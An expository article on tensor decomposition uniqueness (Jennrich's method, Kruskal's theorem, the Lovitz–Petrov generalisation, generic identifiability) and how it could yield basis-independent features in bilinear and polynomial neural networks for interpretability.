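# Unique Tensor Decompositions and Canonical Forms as a Source of Identifiable Features in Polynomial Networks

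## Polynomial networks as tensors, and the problem of arbitrary bases

A polynomial network is a neural network whose outputs are polynomials of its inputs. Ordinary networks alternate linear maps with a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A polynomial network uses powers or products in place of that function. Its weights combine into a tensor, which is an array of numbers with any number of indices, called modes. A matrix is a tensor with two modes. A tensor with three or more modes can often be split into simple parts in only one way, but matrices lack this property. Polynomial networks have therefore attracted people who want to know what a trained network computes, because if the network's tensor has only one set of parts, those parts might be the right units for describing the computation.

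In mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, a feature is usually a direction in a layer's activation space that plays a particular role in the computation. In a classifier of handwritten digits, one feature might respond to a horizontal stroke at the top of a 5. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Examining neurons one at a time is therefore not enough to identify the features.

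Most current methods look for features in activations. Researchers run the network on a dataset, record its activations, and fit a large dictionary of directions so that each recorded vector combines only a few of them. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object that such a dictionary lists the features present without explaining how the weights construct them. The dictionary also depends on the data. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparing its outputs before and after this training barely revealed the change when the images had no diamond. The weights contain such a mechanism whether or not the data trigger it, which is one reason to look for features in the weights alone.

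### A bilinear layer written as a tensor

That is hard for a ReLU layer, because all the inputs together determine whether each neuron passes its signal on. It is easier for a bilinear layer, which computes D((Wx)⊙(Vx)). The linear maps W and V each act on the input x, the layer multiplies the results entry by entry (⊙), and a third linear map D takes the products to the output.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed analysing such layers as third-order tensors, and the step is short. The h-th product is (Σᵢ W(h,i)xᵢ)(Σⱼ V(h,j)xⱼ). Multiplying out gives a coefficient W(h,i)V(h,j) for each pair of inputs, and Sharkey's tensor holds these coefficients. Including the output map D as well, as Pearce and colleagues usually do, gives

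T(k,i,j) = Σₕ D(k,h) W(h,i) V(h,j),

and output k is the sum of T(k,i,j)xᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs. The layer is nonlinear in x, yet this one array describes it completely. Biases fit the same scheme if one appends a constant 1 to the input.

For example, a network with two inputs, two products and two outputs could have W = (1 1; 1 0), V = (1 −1; 0 1) and D = (1 4; 0 2), where a semicolon starts a new row. The first product is (x₁+x₂)(x₁−x₂) and the second is x₁x₂. D combines these into the outputs x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. At x = (3, 1), the products are 8 and 3, and the outputs are 20 and 6.

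The slice of T for the first output is (1 3; 1 −1). Its off-diagonal entries, 3 and 1, both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output. Replacing each with their average gives the symmetric matrix Q = (1 2; 2 −1), and the output is xᵀQx. Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that, after this averaging, two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their tensors are equal. So once the input and output coordinates are fixed, the symmetrised tensor depends only on the function. The rows of W and V, which are the layer's neurons, give one way to split that tensor into parts, but there may be others.

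The method is convenient, but it applies only to networks with the right architecture. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that this restriction excludes most state-of-the-art models. In language modelling, Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched the loss of standard gated layers at equal training time and did marginally worse on equal data. The approach is also young. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey covering topics from token representation to compression, ranks interpretability as the second least developed use of tensors in language models, ahead of only tokenisation.

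### The rotation problem

Describing how a layer builds its features requires picking some directions to start from. Sharkey already acknowledged in the note that this choice "will always be somewhat arbitrary", because a linear map has no privileged basis.

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks. Charles Spearman gave a set of tests to a group of students and arranged the marks in a matrix M, one row per student and one column per test. The matrix was close to rank two. In the version of the story told by Roughgarden and Valiant (2024), in *Tensors, and Low-Rank Tensor Recovery*, Spearman's explanation was that each student has a mathematical and a verbal ability, and each test draws on the two in its own proportions. In symbols M = ABᵀ, where the two columns of A hold the students' abilities and the two columns of B hold the tests' demands. But for every invertible matrix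 G,

M = ABᵀ = (AG)(G⁻¹Bᵀ),

so AG and G⁻¹Bᵀ fit the marks exactly as well. Moitra, in *Tensor Decompositions and Their Applications*, gives the usual name for this, the rotation problem, although G can be any invertible matrix and need not be a rotation.

Suppose two students take two tests and their marks are M = (3 1; 1 3). Here are two factorisations, each written as a sum of two rank-one terms:

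M = (1, 1)ᵀ(2, 2) + (1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1)

M = (1, 0)ᵀ(3, 1) + (0, 1)ᵀ(1, 3)

In the first account, the students have the same general ability and differ only in which test suits them. In the second, there is no general ability, and each student has one talent that the other lacks entirely. The matrix G = ½(1 1; 1 −1) turns the first account into the second, and other choices of G give infinitely many more. All of them fit the marks equally well, so names like "general ability" or "talent for the first test" describe a choice of G. Even if the students did have two distinct abilities, the factorisation would not recover them.

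Extra conditions can make the factorization unique. If the factors must be orthogonal, only the first account remains, which is the singular value decomposition of M. But the analyst imposes that orthogonality, and real abilities may well overlap. Roughgarden and Valiant suggest that this is perhaps the main reason the fourth and fifth singular vectors of a dataset are often harder to interpret than the top two or three.

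The same algebra applies inside networks. When one linear map W₁ feeds directly into another, W₂, the product W₂W₁ equals (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) for any invertible matrix G (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). The hidden units of a purely linear network therefore have no fixed meaning. A third tensor mode removes this freedom to choose G arbitrarily, under a condition found by Joseph Kruskal.

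### Three formats and the freedom each leaves

How much freedom survives depends on the format in which one writes the tensor. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, review the main ones. For a tensor with three modes, the CP decomposition is

T(i,j,k) = Σᵣ A(i,r) B(j,r) C(k,r).

Each value of r contributes one rank-one term, an outer product of three vectors, and the tensor's rank is the smallest number of such terms that sum to it. The decomposition is unique if the only possible changes are reordering the terms and rescaling the vectors within a term in ways that leave their outer product the same. The formula for a bilinear layer is already a sum of this kind, with one term per neuron. The number of terms can exceed the dimensions of the tensor, which matters for superposition, where features outnumber dimensions.

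The Tucker decomposition allows every column of one factor matrix to combine with every column of the others:

T(i,j,k) = Σ S(p,q,r) A(i,p) B(j,q) C(k,r), summed over p, q and r.

Here S is a core tensor, usually small. Replacing A by AG and multiplying the core along its first mode by G⁻¹ leaves the full tensor unchanged, and the same is true for B and C. Each mode therefore allows an arbitrary invertible matrix, so the rotation problem recurs in all three. A CP decomposition is a Tucker decomposition whose core is zero off the diagonal, a pattern that most choices of G destroy.

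A tensor train, which physicists call a matrix product state, is a chain of small tensors:

T(i,j,k) = Σ A(i,p) B(p,j,q) C(q,k), summed over p and q.

The summed indices p and q are bonds. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse on a bond, then absorbing one into the tensor on the left and the other into the tensor on the right, leaves T unchanged. This is gauge freedom, and Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, point out that it gives every tensor infinitely many equivalent sets of local tensors. Canonical forms are standard choices among these sets, and they reduce or remove the freedom by imposing conditions such as orthogonality. *Tensor network structured neural networks* (2026) studies models that take the local tensors as input. Such a model can give different predictions for the same tensor unless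 everyone writes the tensor in common coordinates.

CP is the format that can be unique, but finding a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general, though good algorithms exist for many cases. Standard linear algebra computes Tucker decompositions and tensor trains efficiently. As one of several ways to proceed, Sharkey suggested the higher-order singular value decomposition, a Tucker decomposition with orthogonal factors. It is easy to compute, but it fixes the basis by convention, much as the singular value decomposition did for the students' marks.

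### What "unique" and "identifiable" mean

A decomposition is essentially unique if every other decomposition with the same number of terms differs from it only in the order of the terms and the scaling of vectors within a term. A property is generic if it holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have it with probability one.

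Identifiability is the corresponding notion for a network's parameters. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) count two sets of parameters as equivalent if permuting and rescaling hidden neurons turns one into the other. An architecture is globally identifiable if, for generic parameters, all sets that give the same function are equivalent. It is finitely identifiable if, for generic parameters, only finitely many non-equivalent sets give the same function. Finite identifiability is weaker because several different sets of neurons could still give the same function, but it rules out a continuum of them.

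The running example is a square-activation layer, the special case of a bilinear layer in which W and V are equal. It has three inputs, two neurons and two outputs, and computes b₁(a₁·x)² + b₂(a₂·x)², where a₁ and a₂ are the neurons' input weights and b₁ and b₂ their output weights. Multiplying a₁ by any nonzero α and b₁ by α⁻² does not change the function. If a₁ and a₂ are linearly independent and so are b₁ and b₂, the only weight changes that preserve the function are rescaling neurons in this way and swapping them. Random weights meet both conditions, so the architecture is globally identifiable.

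Both conditions matter. If a₁ = a₂, the function is (b₁ + b₂)(a₁·x)², which fixes only the sum of the output weights. If the layer has a single output, the tensor is just a matrix, and the rotation problem returns. For example, such a layer can compute x₁² + x₂², which equals (x₁cos t + x₂sin t)² + (x₂cos t − x₁sin t)² for every angle t. Each angle gives a different pair of neurons, so not even finite identifiability holds.

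A generic theorem does not by itself cover a particular trained network, because training does not draw weights at random and might push two neurons towards the same direction.

### The multiplied space and the bond

Stacking bilinear layers creates two kinds of internal space that behave very differently. If the first layer computes h = D₁((W₁x)⊙(V₁x)) and the second computes D₂((W₂h)⊙(V₂h)), the output has degree four in x. With L layers, the degree reaches 2ᴸ. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) unfolds such a stack into a tree of small tensors joined by bonds.

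The vector h corresponds to a bond in the tensor network. No operation acts on h between the output map D₁ of one layer and the input maps W₂ and V₂ of the next, so we can replace D₁ by GD₁, W₂ by W₂G⁻¹ and V₂ by V₂G⁻¹ for any invertible G. This leaves the network's function unchanged but can change every coordinate of h.

The layer multiplies the vectors W₁x and V₁x entry by entry, and most changes of basis for these vectors cannot be undone after the multiplication. Suppose invertible matrices P and Q change the bases of the two factors and a third matrix R undoes the change afterwards, so that R((Pa)⊙(Qb)) = a⊙b for all vectors a and b of length n. Let a be the i-th coordinate vector and b the j-th, with i ≠ j. Their entrywise product is zero, so column i of P and column j of Q have no nonzero entry in the same row. The n−1 columns of Q other than the i-th are linearly independent, so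 together they have nonzero entries in at least n−1 rows, and column i of P can be nonzero only in the one remaining row. The same argument works with P and Q exchanged. Both matrices can therefore only reorder and rescale coordinates, and they must use the same order.

*Geometric Complexity Theory and Tensor Rank* (Bürgisser and Ikenmeyer, 2010) states the full result, in which the three scaling factors for each entry multiply to one and all three matrices share one permutation. *Concise tensors with maximal symmetries* (2026) cites the same fact for the diagonal tensor, which represents entrywise multiplication and has ones where its three indices agree and zeros elsewhere. At a width of 256, the multiplied space allows 512 free scaling numbers, while a bond allows 65,536 free parameters.

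In the many networks that add a layer's input to its output, the bases of neighbouring bonds can't be chosen independently, because a change of basis on one requires the same change on the next. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that if this residual stream starts in a fixed basis, such as pixels, that basis carries through and fixes the gauge. In the multiplied space, the argument above rules out changes of basis but does not show that the neurons are unique. W₁x and V₁x come from the same x and may reach only part of their space, so a quite different set of neurons could still produce the same tensor.

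We need to know which of these facts give features that do not depend on a choice of basis, and when they fail to do so. In the multiplied space, this depends on whether the layer's tensor has only one decomposition of the relevant kind, and whether that decomposition remains stable under small changes in the weights. On the bonds, no basis is unique without an added convention, and the directions that convention selects may have no special role in the computation. Even provably unique factors might not be interpretable to people.

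## Kruskal's theorem: why a third mode removes the rotation

Spearman's students sat each test once, and any invertible matrix G could mix their supposed abilities without changing any of their marks. Suppose they sat the same tests twice, once rested and once tired, and that tiredness weakened their mathematical ability more than their verbal ability. The two tables of marks form a tensor whose modes are students, tests and occasions. Each table alone still has the rotation problem, but a factorisation of both together must use the same abilities and the same test demands in each table, changing only how strongly each ability counts. In general, only one factorisation satisfies this constraint.

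### Jennrich's argument

Write the tensor as a sum of r terms, T = a₁⊗b₁⊗c₁ + … + aᵣ⊗bᵣ⊗cᵣ, where ⊗ is the outer product, and let the a's, b's and c's be the columns of three factor matrices A, B and C. Fixing the third index at k gives a matrix, the k-th slice of the tensor:

Sₖ = A · diag(C(k,1), …, C(k,r)) · Bᵀ.

All the slices share A and B and differ only in the diagonal matrix between them. If A and B are square and invertible, multiplying one slice by the inverse of another cancels B:

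S₁S₂⁻¹ = A · diag(C(1,1)/C(2,1), …, C(1,r)/C(2,r)) · A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of S₁S₂⁻¹, which we can compute from T without knowing A. If the ratios on the diagonal all differ, these are the only eigenvectors, up to scaling.

For example, take a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1, 1), b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (0, 1), c₁ = (1, 1) and c₂ = (2, 1). Since B is the identity, each slice is A with its columns rescaled, so S₁ = (1 2; 0 2) and S₂ = (1 1; 0 1). The eigenvectors of S₁S₂⁻¹ = (1 1; 0 2) are a₁ = (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and a₂ = (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2. The other two factors follow from A⁻¹S₁ = (1 0; 0 2) and A⁻¹S₂ = (1 0; 0 1), because row i of A⁻¹Sₖ is bᵢ multiplied by the k-th entry of cᵢ. The first rows give b₁ = (1, 0) and c₁ = (1, 1), and the second rows give b₂ = (0, 1) and c₂ = (2, 1).

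If c₂ is instead (1, 1), it is parallel to c₁, and both slices become (1 1; 0 1). Their quotient is the identity, so every vector is an eigenvector. The second slice repeats the first, and the rotation problem returns. For instance, the terms (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 1) and (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1) sum to the same matrix as the original pair. In the students' case, this would happen if tiredness weakened both abilities in the same proportion.

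Rhodes (2013), in *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition*, showed that when several c's are parallel, but the a's are linearly independent and so are the b's, the tensor still determines the direction of those c's and the subspace that the matching a's span, though not the individual a's. In a bilinear layer, the c's are the columns of the output map D, so neurons with parallel c's affect the outputs in the same proportions.

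The method generalizes with small changes. As Sivan (2026) explains in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, A and B need not be square as long as each has linearly independent columns, because one can first compress both modes to r dimensions. Two random weighted sums of all the slices replace S₁ and S₂. With weights x and y, the eigenvalues are the ratios (y·cᵢ)/(x·cᵢ), which are distinct with probability one unless two of the c's are parallel. This gives a uniqueness theorem that Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013), in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors*, trace back to R. Jennrich. The theorem explains why the function of the two-neuron square-activation layer determines its neurons. The input weights serve as both A and B, the output weights serve as C, and linear independence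 in each is enough for the theorem to apply.

### Kruskal's condition

Jennrich's argument works only when there are no more terms than the dimension of its two invertible modes, which excludes superposition. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal, working on a problem from psychometrics, found a condition that allows somewhat more terms.

It uses a stricter version of rank. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent, whereas for ordinary rank a single independent set is enough. The columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) have rank 3. Their Kruskal rank is only 2, because the third column is the sum of the first two. Kruskal's theorem applies to a sum of r ≥ 2 rank-one terms whose factor matrices have Kruskal ranks k_A, k_B and k_C. If

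k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2,

then the tensor has rank r and the decomposition is essentially unique.

In the worked example, all three Kruskal ranks are 2 and r is 2, so both sides equal 6. Making c₁ and c₂ parallel lowers k_C to 1, and the condition fails by one. For a tensor of size n×n×n, no Kruskal rank can exceed n, so the theorem covers at most r = 3n/2 − 1 terms, as Landsberg (2009) notes in *Kruskal's Theorem*. When n is 256, the theorem covers up to 383 terms, while Jennrich's argument covers up to 256. For almost all choices of the vectors, the decomposition stays unique with far more terms than this. Unlike such generic results, Kruskal's condition applies to a particular set of trained weights.

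For m modes, the condition becomes

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ ≥ 2r + m − 1.

For m = 2, the condition becomes k₁ + k₂ ≥ 2r + 1, which no matrix can satisfy because a factor with r columns has Kruskal rank at most r. Each mode beyond the second adds its Kruskal rank to the left side and only 1 to the right, so four modes of dimension 256 allow up to 510 terms. With four or more modes, merging some of them before applying the three-mode theorem sometimes proves uniqueness where the formula above does not.

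### How rank reveals the hidden vectors

Kruskal's own proof took 16 pages, which Landsberg cut to two by avoiding coordinates. It starts from weighted sums of slices. For a vector x, define

Tₓ = (x·c₁)a₁b₁ᵀ + … + (x·cᵣ)aᵣbᵣᵀ.

This is the sum of the slices weighted by the entries of x, so we can compute it without knowing the decomposition. The i-th term vanishes when x is perpendicular to cᵢ. If w terms survive, the rank of Tₓ is at most w, and linear dependences among the a's or b's could make it lower. Sylvester's inequality for the rank of a matrix product limits how much lower:

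rank Tₓ ≥ min(k_A, w) + min(k_B, w) − w.

When w is no larger than both k_A and k_B, the right side equals w, so the rank equals the number of surviving terms. When w is larger than at least one of them, Kruskal's condition makes the right side at least r − k_C + 2. So if Tₓ has rank r − k_C + 1 or less, that rank equals the number of surviving terms.

In the worked example, r − k_C + 1 is 1, so we look for weighted sums of rank one, and there are two up to scale. S₁ − S₂ = (0 1; 0 1) has rank one because x = (1, −1) is perpendicular to c₁, and S₁ − 2S₂ = (−1 0; 0 0) has rank one because x = (1, −2) is perpendicular to c₂. These two sums therefore determine the directions of c₁ and c₂.

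Suppose T has a second decomposition with r terms, whose third-mode vectors are c′₁, …, c′ᵣ. If x leaves only a few of the new terms in Tₓ, then Tₓ has small rank, and when the rank is small it equals the number of original terms that remain. So x must be perpendicular to at least as many of the c's as of the c′s. Kruskal's permutation lemma shows that if this holds for every x perpendicular to enough of the c′s, the two sets of vectors agree up to order and scale. Its proof compares how many vectors of each set lie in a given hyperplane, then in smaller and smaller subspaces, down to single lines. The same reasoning identifies the a's and the b's. The last step is to show that both decompositions combine these vectors into the same terms.

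Rhodes gave a shorter proof that instead builds on Jennrich's eigenvector argument. Multiplying one mode by a matrix that sends chosen columns to zero deletes the terms that contain them. Rhodes deletes terms until the columns of the remaining terms are linearly independent in two modes, applies Jennrich's argument to those terms, and extends the result to all the terms by induction on r.

### Uniqueness when the condition fails

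Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary. Domanov and De Lathauwer list two requirements that every unique decomposition with at least two terms must meet. One is that no factor matrix has parallel columns. If a₁ and a₂ were equal, the first two terms would combine into a₁⊗(b₁⊗c₁ + b₂⊗c₂), and the bracketed sum is a rank-two matrix, which can be split into two rank-one terms in infinitely many ways.

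The other requirement is that the products aᵢ⊗bᵢ are linearly independent, and likewise for the other two pairs of factors. If λ₁a₁⊗b₁ + … + λᵣaᵣ⊗bᵣ = 0 for some numbers λᵢ that are not all zero, we could add λᵢv to each cᵢ, for any vector v, without changing the total.

Decompositions that meet these requirements but not Kruskal's condition need closer study. For two or three terms, Kruskal's condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For four terms, it is necessary whenever each factor's Kruskal rank equals its ordinary rank. Harm Derksen proved that no weaker inequality in the Kruskal ranks alone could guarantee uniqueness, because some decompositions that miss the condition by one are not unique, though others are.

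Here is an example with four terms, writing e₁, e₂, … for the coordinate vectors:

| Term | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁ | e₁ | e₁ |
| 2 | e₂ | e₂ | e₂ |
| 3 | e₁ + e₂ | e₃ | e₃ |
| 4 | e₃ | e₁ + e₂ + e₃ | e₄ |

The Kruskal ranks are 2, 3 and 4. They sum to 9, while Kruskal's theorem requires 10. To check uniqueness directly, note that the four slices of this tensor are the rank-one matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ. Any other decomposition into four terms would supply four rank-one matrices that span the same space, so we need to find every rank-one matrix in that space. A general element has the form

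d₁a₁b₁ᵀ + d₂a₂b₂ᵀ + d₃a₃b₃ᵀ + d₄a₄b₄ᵀ = (d₁ 0 d₃; 0 d₂ d₃; d₄ d₄ d₄).

This matrix has rank one only if every 2×2 determinant within it is zero. These conditions imply dᵢdⱼ = 0 for every pair i ≠ j, so only one coefficient can be nonzero. The four original matrices are therefore the only rank-one matrices in the space, up to scale, and the decomposition is essentially unique.

Domanov and De Lathauwer describe the same test as necessary and sufficient when the columns of C are linearly independent. In the second part of their study, they extend their conditions to cases where none of the three factor matrices has linearly independent columns.

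### Checking subsets of terms

In this example, the dependence among a₁, a₂ and a₃ lowers the Kruskal rank of the whole factor matrix, although the fourth term has nothing to do with it. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, avoid this by using ordinary ranks and testing each subset of terms separately. For a subset S, let dⱼ(S) be the dimension of the space that its vectors span in mode j. The decomposition is essentially unique if

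d₁(S) + … + dₘ(S) ≥ 2|S| + m − 1

for every subset S of two or more terms, where |S| is the number of terms in it. Every decomposition that meets Kruskal's condition also meets this one.

The four-term example satisfies the condition. All four terms together span 3, 3 and 4 dimensions in the three modes, which add up to the required 10. Sets of three terms need a total of 8. Terms 1, 2 and 3 give exactly 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, and the other sets of three give 9. Each pair gives the required 6.

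The proof replaces Kruskal's permutation lemma with what Lovitz and Petrov call a splitting theorem. A set of rank-one tensors splits if we can divide it into two groups whose spans share only the zero tensor. By the theorem, a set must split if it contains few enough tensors relative to the dimensions they span in each mode. Given two decompositions of the same tensor, we combine the terms of the first with the negatives of the terms of the second. The combined set sums to zero. Under the Lovitz–Petrov condition it also splits, and because the two spans share only zero, each group must sum to zero. Repeating the argument within the groups leaves pairs, each containing one term from the first decomposition and the negative of an equal term from the second.

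### Approximation with fewer terms

A rank-r tensor can sometimes be a limit of tensors with lower rank, which doesn't happen with matrices. If a and b are linearly independent, then a⊗a⊗b + a⊗b⊗a + b⊗a⊗a has rank three. Yet the two-term tensor

(1/ε)[(a+εb)⊗(a+εb)⊗(a+εb) − a⊗a⊗a]

approaches it as ε shrinks to zero. The two terms grow without limit and almost cancel. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms that can approximate it arbitrarily well in this way, so here it is two.

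Kruskal's theorem covers rank but not border rank. In August 2026, Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz proved in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* that rank and border rank are equal under Kruskal's condition, and even under the weaker condition k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 1. So fitting such a tensor with fewer terms than its rank always leaves an error of at least some fixed positive size. The weaker condition does not guarantee uniqueness. The worked example with parallel c's satisfies it, since 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and has border rank two but many decompositions.

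Their proof again uses the vectors x for which Tₓ has low rank. If a tensor has fewer terms, x has to remove fewer of them to bring the rank down to a given level, so the space of suitable x is larger. The dimension of this space cannot fall when a sequence of tensors converges. A tensor that satisfies their condition therefore has too small a space of suitable x to be a limit of tensors with fewer than r terms.

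### Finding the decomposition

Jennrich's argument proves uniqueness and also gives an algorithm for finding the decomposition. Most proofs of Kruskal's theorem show only that a second decomposition cannot exist. In 2014 Aditya Bhaskara and colleagues offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decompose every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition.

*An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, ICALP 2026) gives a partial answer. Suppose that Kruskal's condition holds with equality and that k is the smallest of the three Kruskal ranks. The algorithm randomly projects the corresponding mode down to k dimensions, then searches for the weighted sums of slices with the lowest rank, which is r − k + 1. A weighted sum has this rank exactly when its weight vector x is perpendicular to k − 1 of the projected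 vectors.

Each projected vector defines a hyperplane of x's perpendicular to it, so every solution is a point where k − 1 of these hyperplanes meet. These hyperplanes contain more of the solutions than any other hyperplane does, so the algorithm can identify them and recover the projected vectors. Finally, it removes k − 2 terms, applies Jennrich's method to the rest, and solves for whatever is still missing.

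The running time is at most (n₁+n₂+n₃) to a power proportional to k, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the dimensions of the tensor. This is polynomial when k is bounded, which includes cases close to Jennrich's, such as Kruskal ranks r, r−1 and 3, for which no one had previously proved even a subexponential bound. The method is impractical when the ranks are large and equal. For a 256×256×256 tensor with 383 terms, k is 256, and the hyperplanes have more than 10¹⁰⁰ meeting points. Bhargava and colleagues describe their method as the first algorithmic proof of the theorem, although Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz credit an earlier one to Domanov and De Lathauwer. The earlier algorithm is not polynomial in general either.

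Sivan then answered the 2014 question completely with a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that works under the Lovitz–Petrov condition, and so under Kruskal's, without searching for low-rank sums. For three modes, it contracts T with a random vector along one mode at a time, which gives three matrices. It arranges these as blocks of a skew-symmetric matrix (one equal to minus its transpose) of size n₁+n₂+n₃. Each term of the decomposition adds exactly 2 to the rank of this matrix, so the 383 terms of the 256×256×256 tensor fit, using 766 of the 768 dimensions.

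To separate the terms, the algorithm builds a second matrix in the same way, using vectors drawn at random from the null space of the first. It then computes the quotient of the two matrices on the space where both are invertible. As in Jennrich's method, each term has its own eigenvalue, but here the eigenspace is two-dimensional. Projecting onto one eigenspace isolates one term, and the algorithm can then read that term's three vectors from the blocks.

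Sivan also showed how to check the result. Kruskal's condition is NP-hard to verify, and Bhargava and colleagues concluded that they could not efficiently certify their algorithm's output without knowing in advance that the condition held. Sivan gives a polynomial-time test for the weaker Lovitz–Petrov condition, even though it appears to require checking every subset S of the terms. The test is possible because the sum of the ranks minus 2|S| is a submodular function, meaning that adding a term to a subset never increases the function by more than adding the same term to a smaller subset contained in the first. Standard algorithms can minimise such functions efficiently without listing the subsets.

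For a trained network, this check may matter more than the search, because the weights already supply a decomposition with one term per neuron. If the neurons pass, no other set of as many or fewer rank-one terms gives the same tensor T. If they fail, the decomposition might still be unique. For a bilinear layer with different W and V, passing does not show that the function determines the neurons, because the function fixes only the symmetrised tensor. Trained networks also need robust versions of the theorem, because rank does not measure how close vectors are to linear dependence. Two neurons whose output weights differ in direction by a millionth of a degree count as non-parallel, even though a minute change in the weights could bring the rotation back.

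## Unique decompositions with more components than dimensions

If networks store features in superposition, a method that finds at most n components in n dimensions will miss many of the features. Hidden layers are also usually wider than their inputs, often by a factor of four in language models. A bilinear layer with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and 1,024 neurons gives a 256×256×256 tensor as a sum of 1,024 terms, but Kruskal's theorem can prove uniqueness for at most 383. Almost all tensors built from far more terms than that still have unique decompositions, but it is harder to prove uniqueness for a particular tensor or to find its decomposition.

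### Counting parameters

The three vectors in a rank-one term a⊗b⊗c have n₁+n₂+n₃ entries. Two of them are redundant, because c can absorb any rescaling of a and b. A sum of r terms therefore has r(n₁+n₂+n₃−2) free parameters, while the tensor has n₁n₂n₃ entries. If the parameters outnumber the entries, a typical sum of r terms has infinitely many decompositions, just as one equation in two unknowns has a line of solutions. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2011) shows that uniqueness for almost all tensors therefore requires r ≤ n₁n₂n₃/(n₁+n₂+n₃−2). For an n×n×n tensor, the limit is n³/(3n−2), or about n²/3.

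Decompositions can fail to be unique even below this limit. A sum of five terms in a 4×4×3 tensor has 45 parameters for 48 entries, yet it has infinitely many decompositions. Five general terms always lie on a curve a(t)⊗b(t)⊗c(t), where the entries of a and b are cubic polynomials in t and those of c are quadratic. Their products have degree 8 and therefore nine coefficients, so the curve spans only nine dimensions. Five points on the curve, each with its own position and scale, have ten parameters, one more than the number of dimensions. We can therefore slide the points along the curve and adjust their scales without changing their sum. Geometers call a format defective at r terms if the sums of r terms fill fewer dimensions than the parameter count predicts.

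Uniqueness can also fail without defectivity. A general sum of six terms in a 4×4×4 tensor has exactly two decompositions, even though the terms have only 60 parameters for 64 entries. Chiantini and Ottaviani show that six general terms lie on a curve spanning 12 dimensions. Weighted sums of six points on this curve also have 12 parameters, which leaves finitely many decompositions. This case matters in genetics, where a 4×4×4 tensor can record how often the four DNA bases occur together at three positions. If the data mix six types of string, two different sets of types explain the same frequencies.

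Another exception occurs when one mode is much longer than the others. If the c's are linearly independent, the tensor determines only the space that the matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ span. A general space of this kind contains additional rank-one matrices once its dimension exceeds (n₁−1)(n₂−1). For a 3×3×6 tensor with five terms, the space contains six rank-one matrices over the complex numbers, and any five of them give a decomposition. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, proved that almost all decompositions with at most (n₁−1)(n₂−1) terms are unique if n₁ and n₂ are at least 3 and the third mode is at least as long as the number of terms.

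### What holds for almost all tensors

Geometers prove generic uniqueness by studying the directions in which a tensor can move. The tangent space of each rank-one term contains the directions in which the term moves when one of its vectors changes slightly. By Terracini's 1911 lemma, the tangent spaces of all r terms together span the directions in which a general sum can move while remaining a sum of r terms. The tangent spaces of the terms in any second decomposition would have the same span, so uniqueness follows if no other rank-one tensor has its tangent space inside that span. If a computer confirms this for one random set of terms, uniqueness holds for almost all tensors of that size and rank.

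Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014) ran such a test for every format with up to 15,000 entries, including cubes up to n = 24, in *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*. Uniqueness held at every rank below the generic rank, the number of terms that almost all tensors of that format need. The only exceptions were the three cases above and three others: eight terms in a 6×6×3 tensor, 2n−1 terms in an n×n×2×2 tensor, and five terms in a 2×2×2×2×2 tensor.

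For larger tensors, *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2022) reduces uniqueness to a question about dimension. If sums of r+1 terms are not defective and their parameters do not outnumber the tensor's entries, then almost all sums of r terms have a unique decomposition, given a mild condition on the tangent spaces that rank-one tensors satisfy. The six-term exception is consistent with this, because seven terms in a 4×4×4 tensor would have 70 parameters for 64 entries. The 3×3×3 format is the only defective cubic format, so for all other cubic tensors generic uniqueness holds to within one term of the limit set by the parameter count. Borsoi and colleagues give the same bound in their review.

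| Largest number of terms in an n×n×n tensor | Approximate formula | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennrich's theorem | n | 10 | 100 |
| Kruskal's theorem | 3n/2 − 1 | 14 | 149 |
| Proved unique for almost all tensors | n²/3 | 35 | 3,354 |
| Limit from the parameter count | n²/3 | 35 | 3,355 |

These proofs use complex numbers, but networks have real weights. *Coupled tensor models for probability mass function estimation* (2025) notes that generic uniqueness over the complex numbers implies generic uniqueness over the real numbers.

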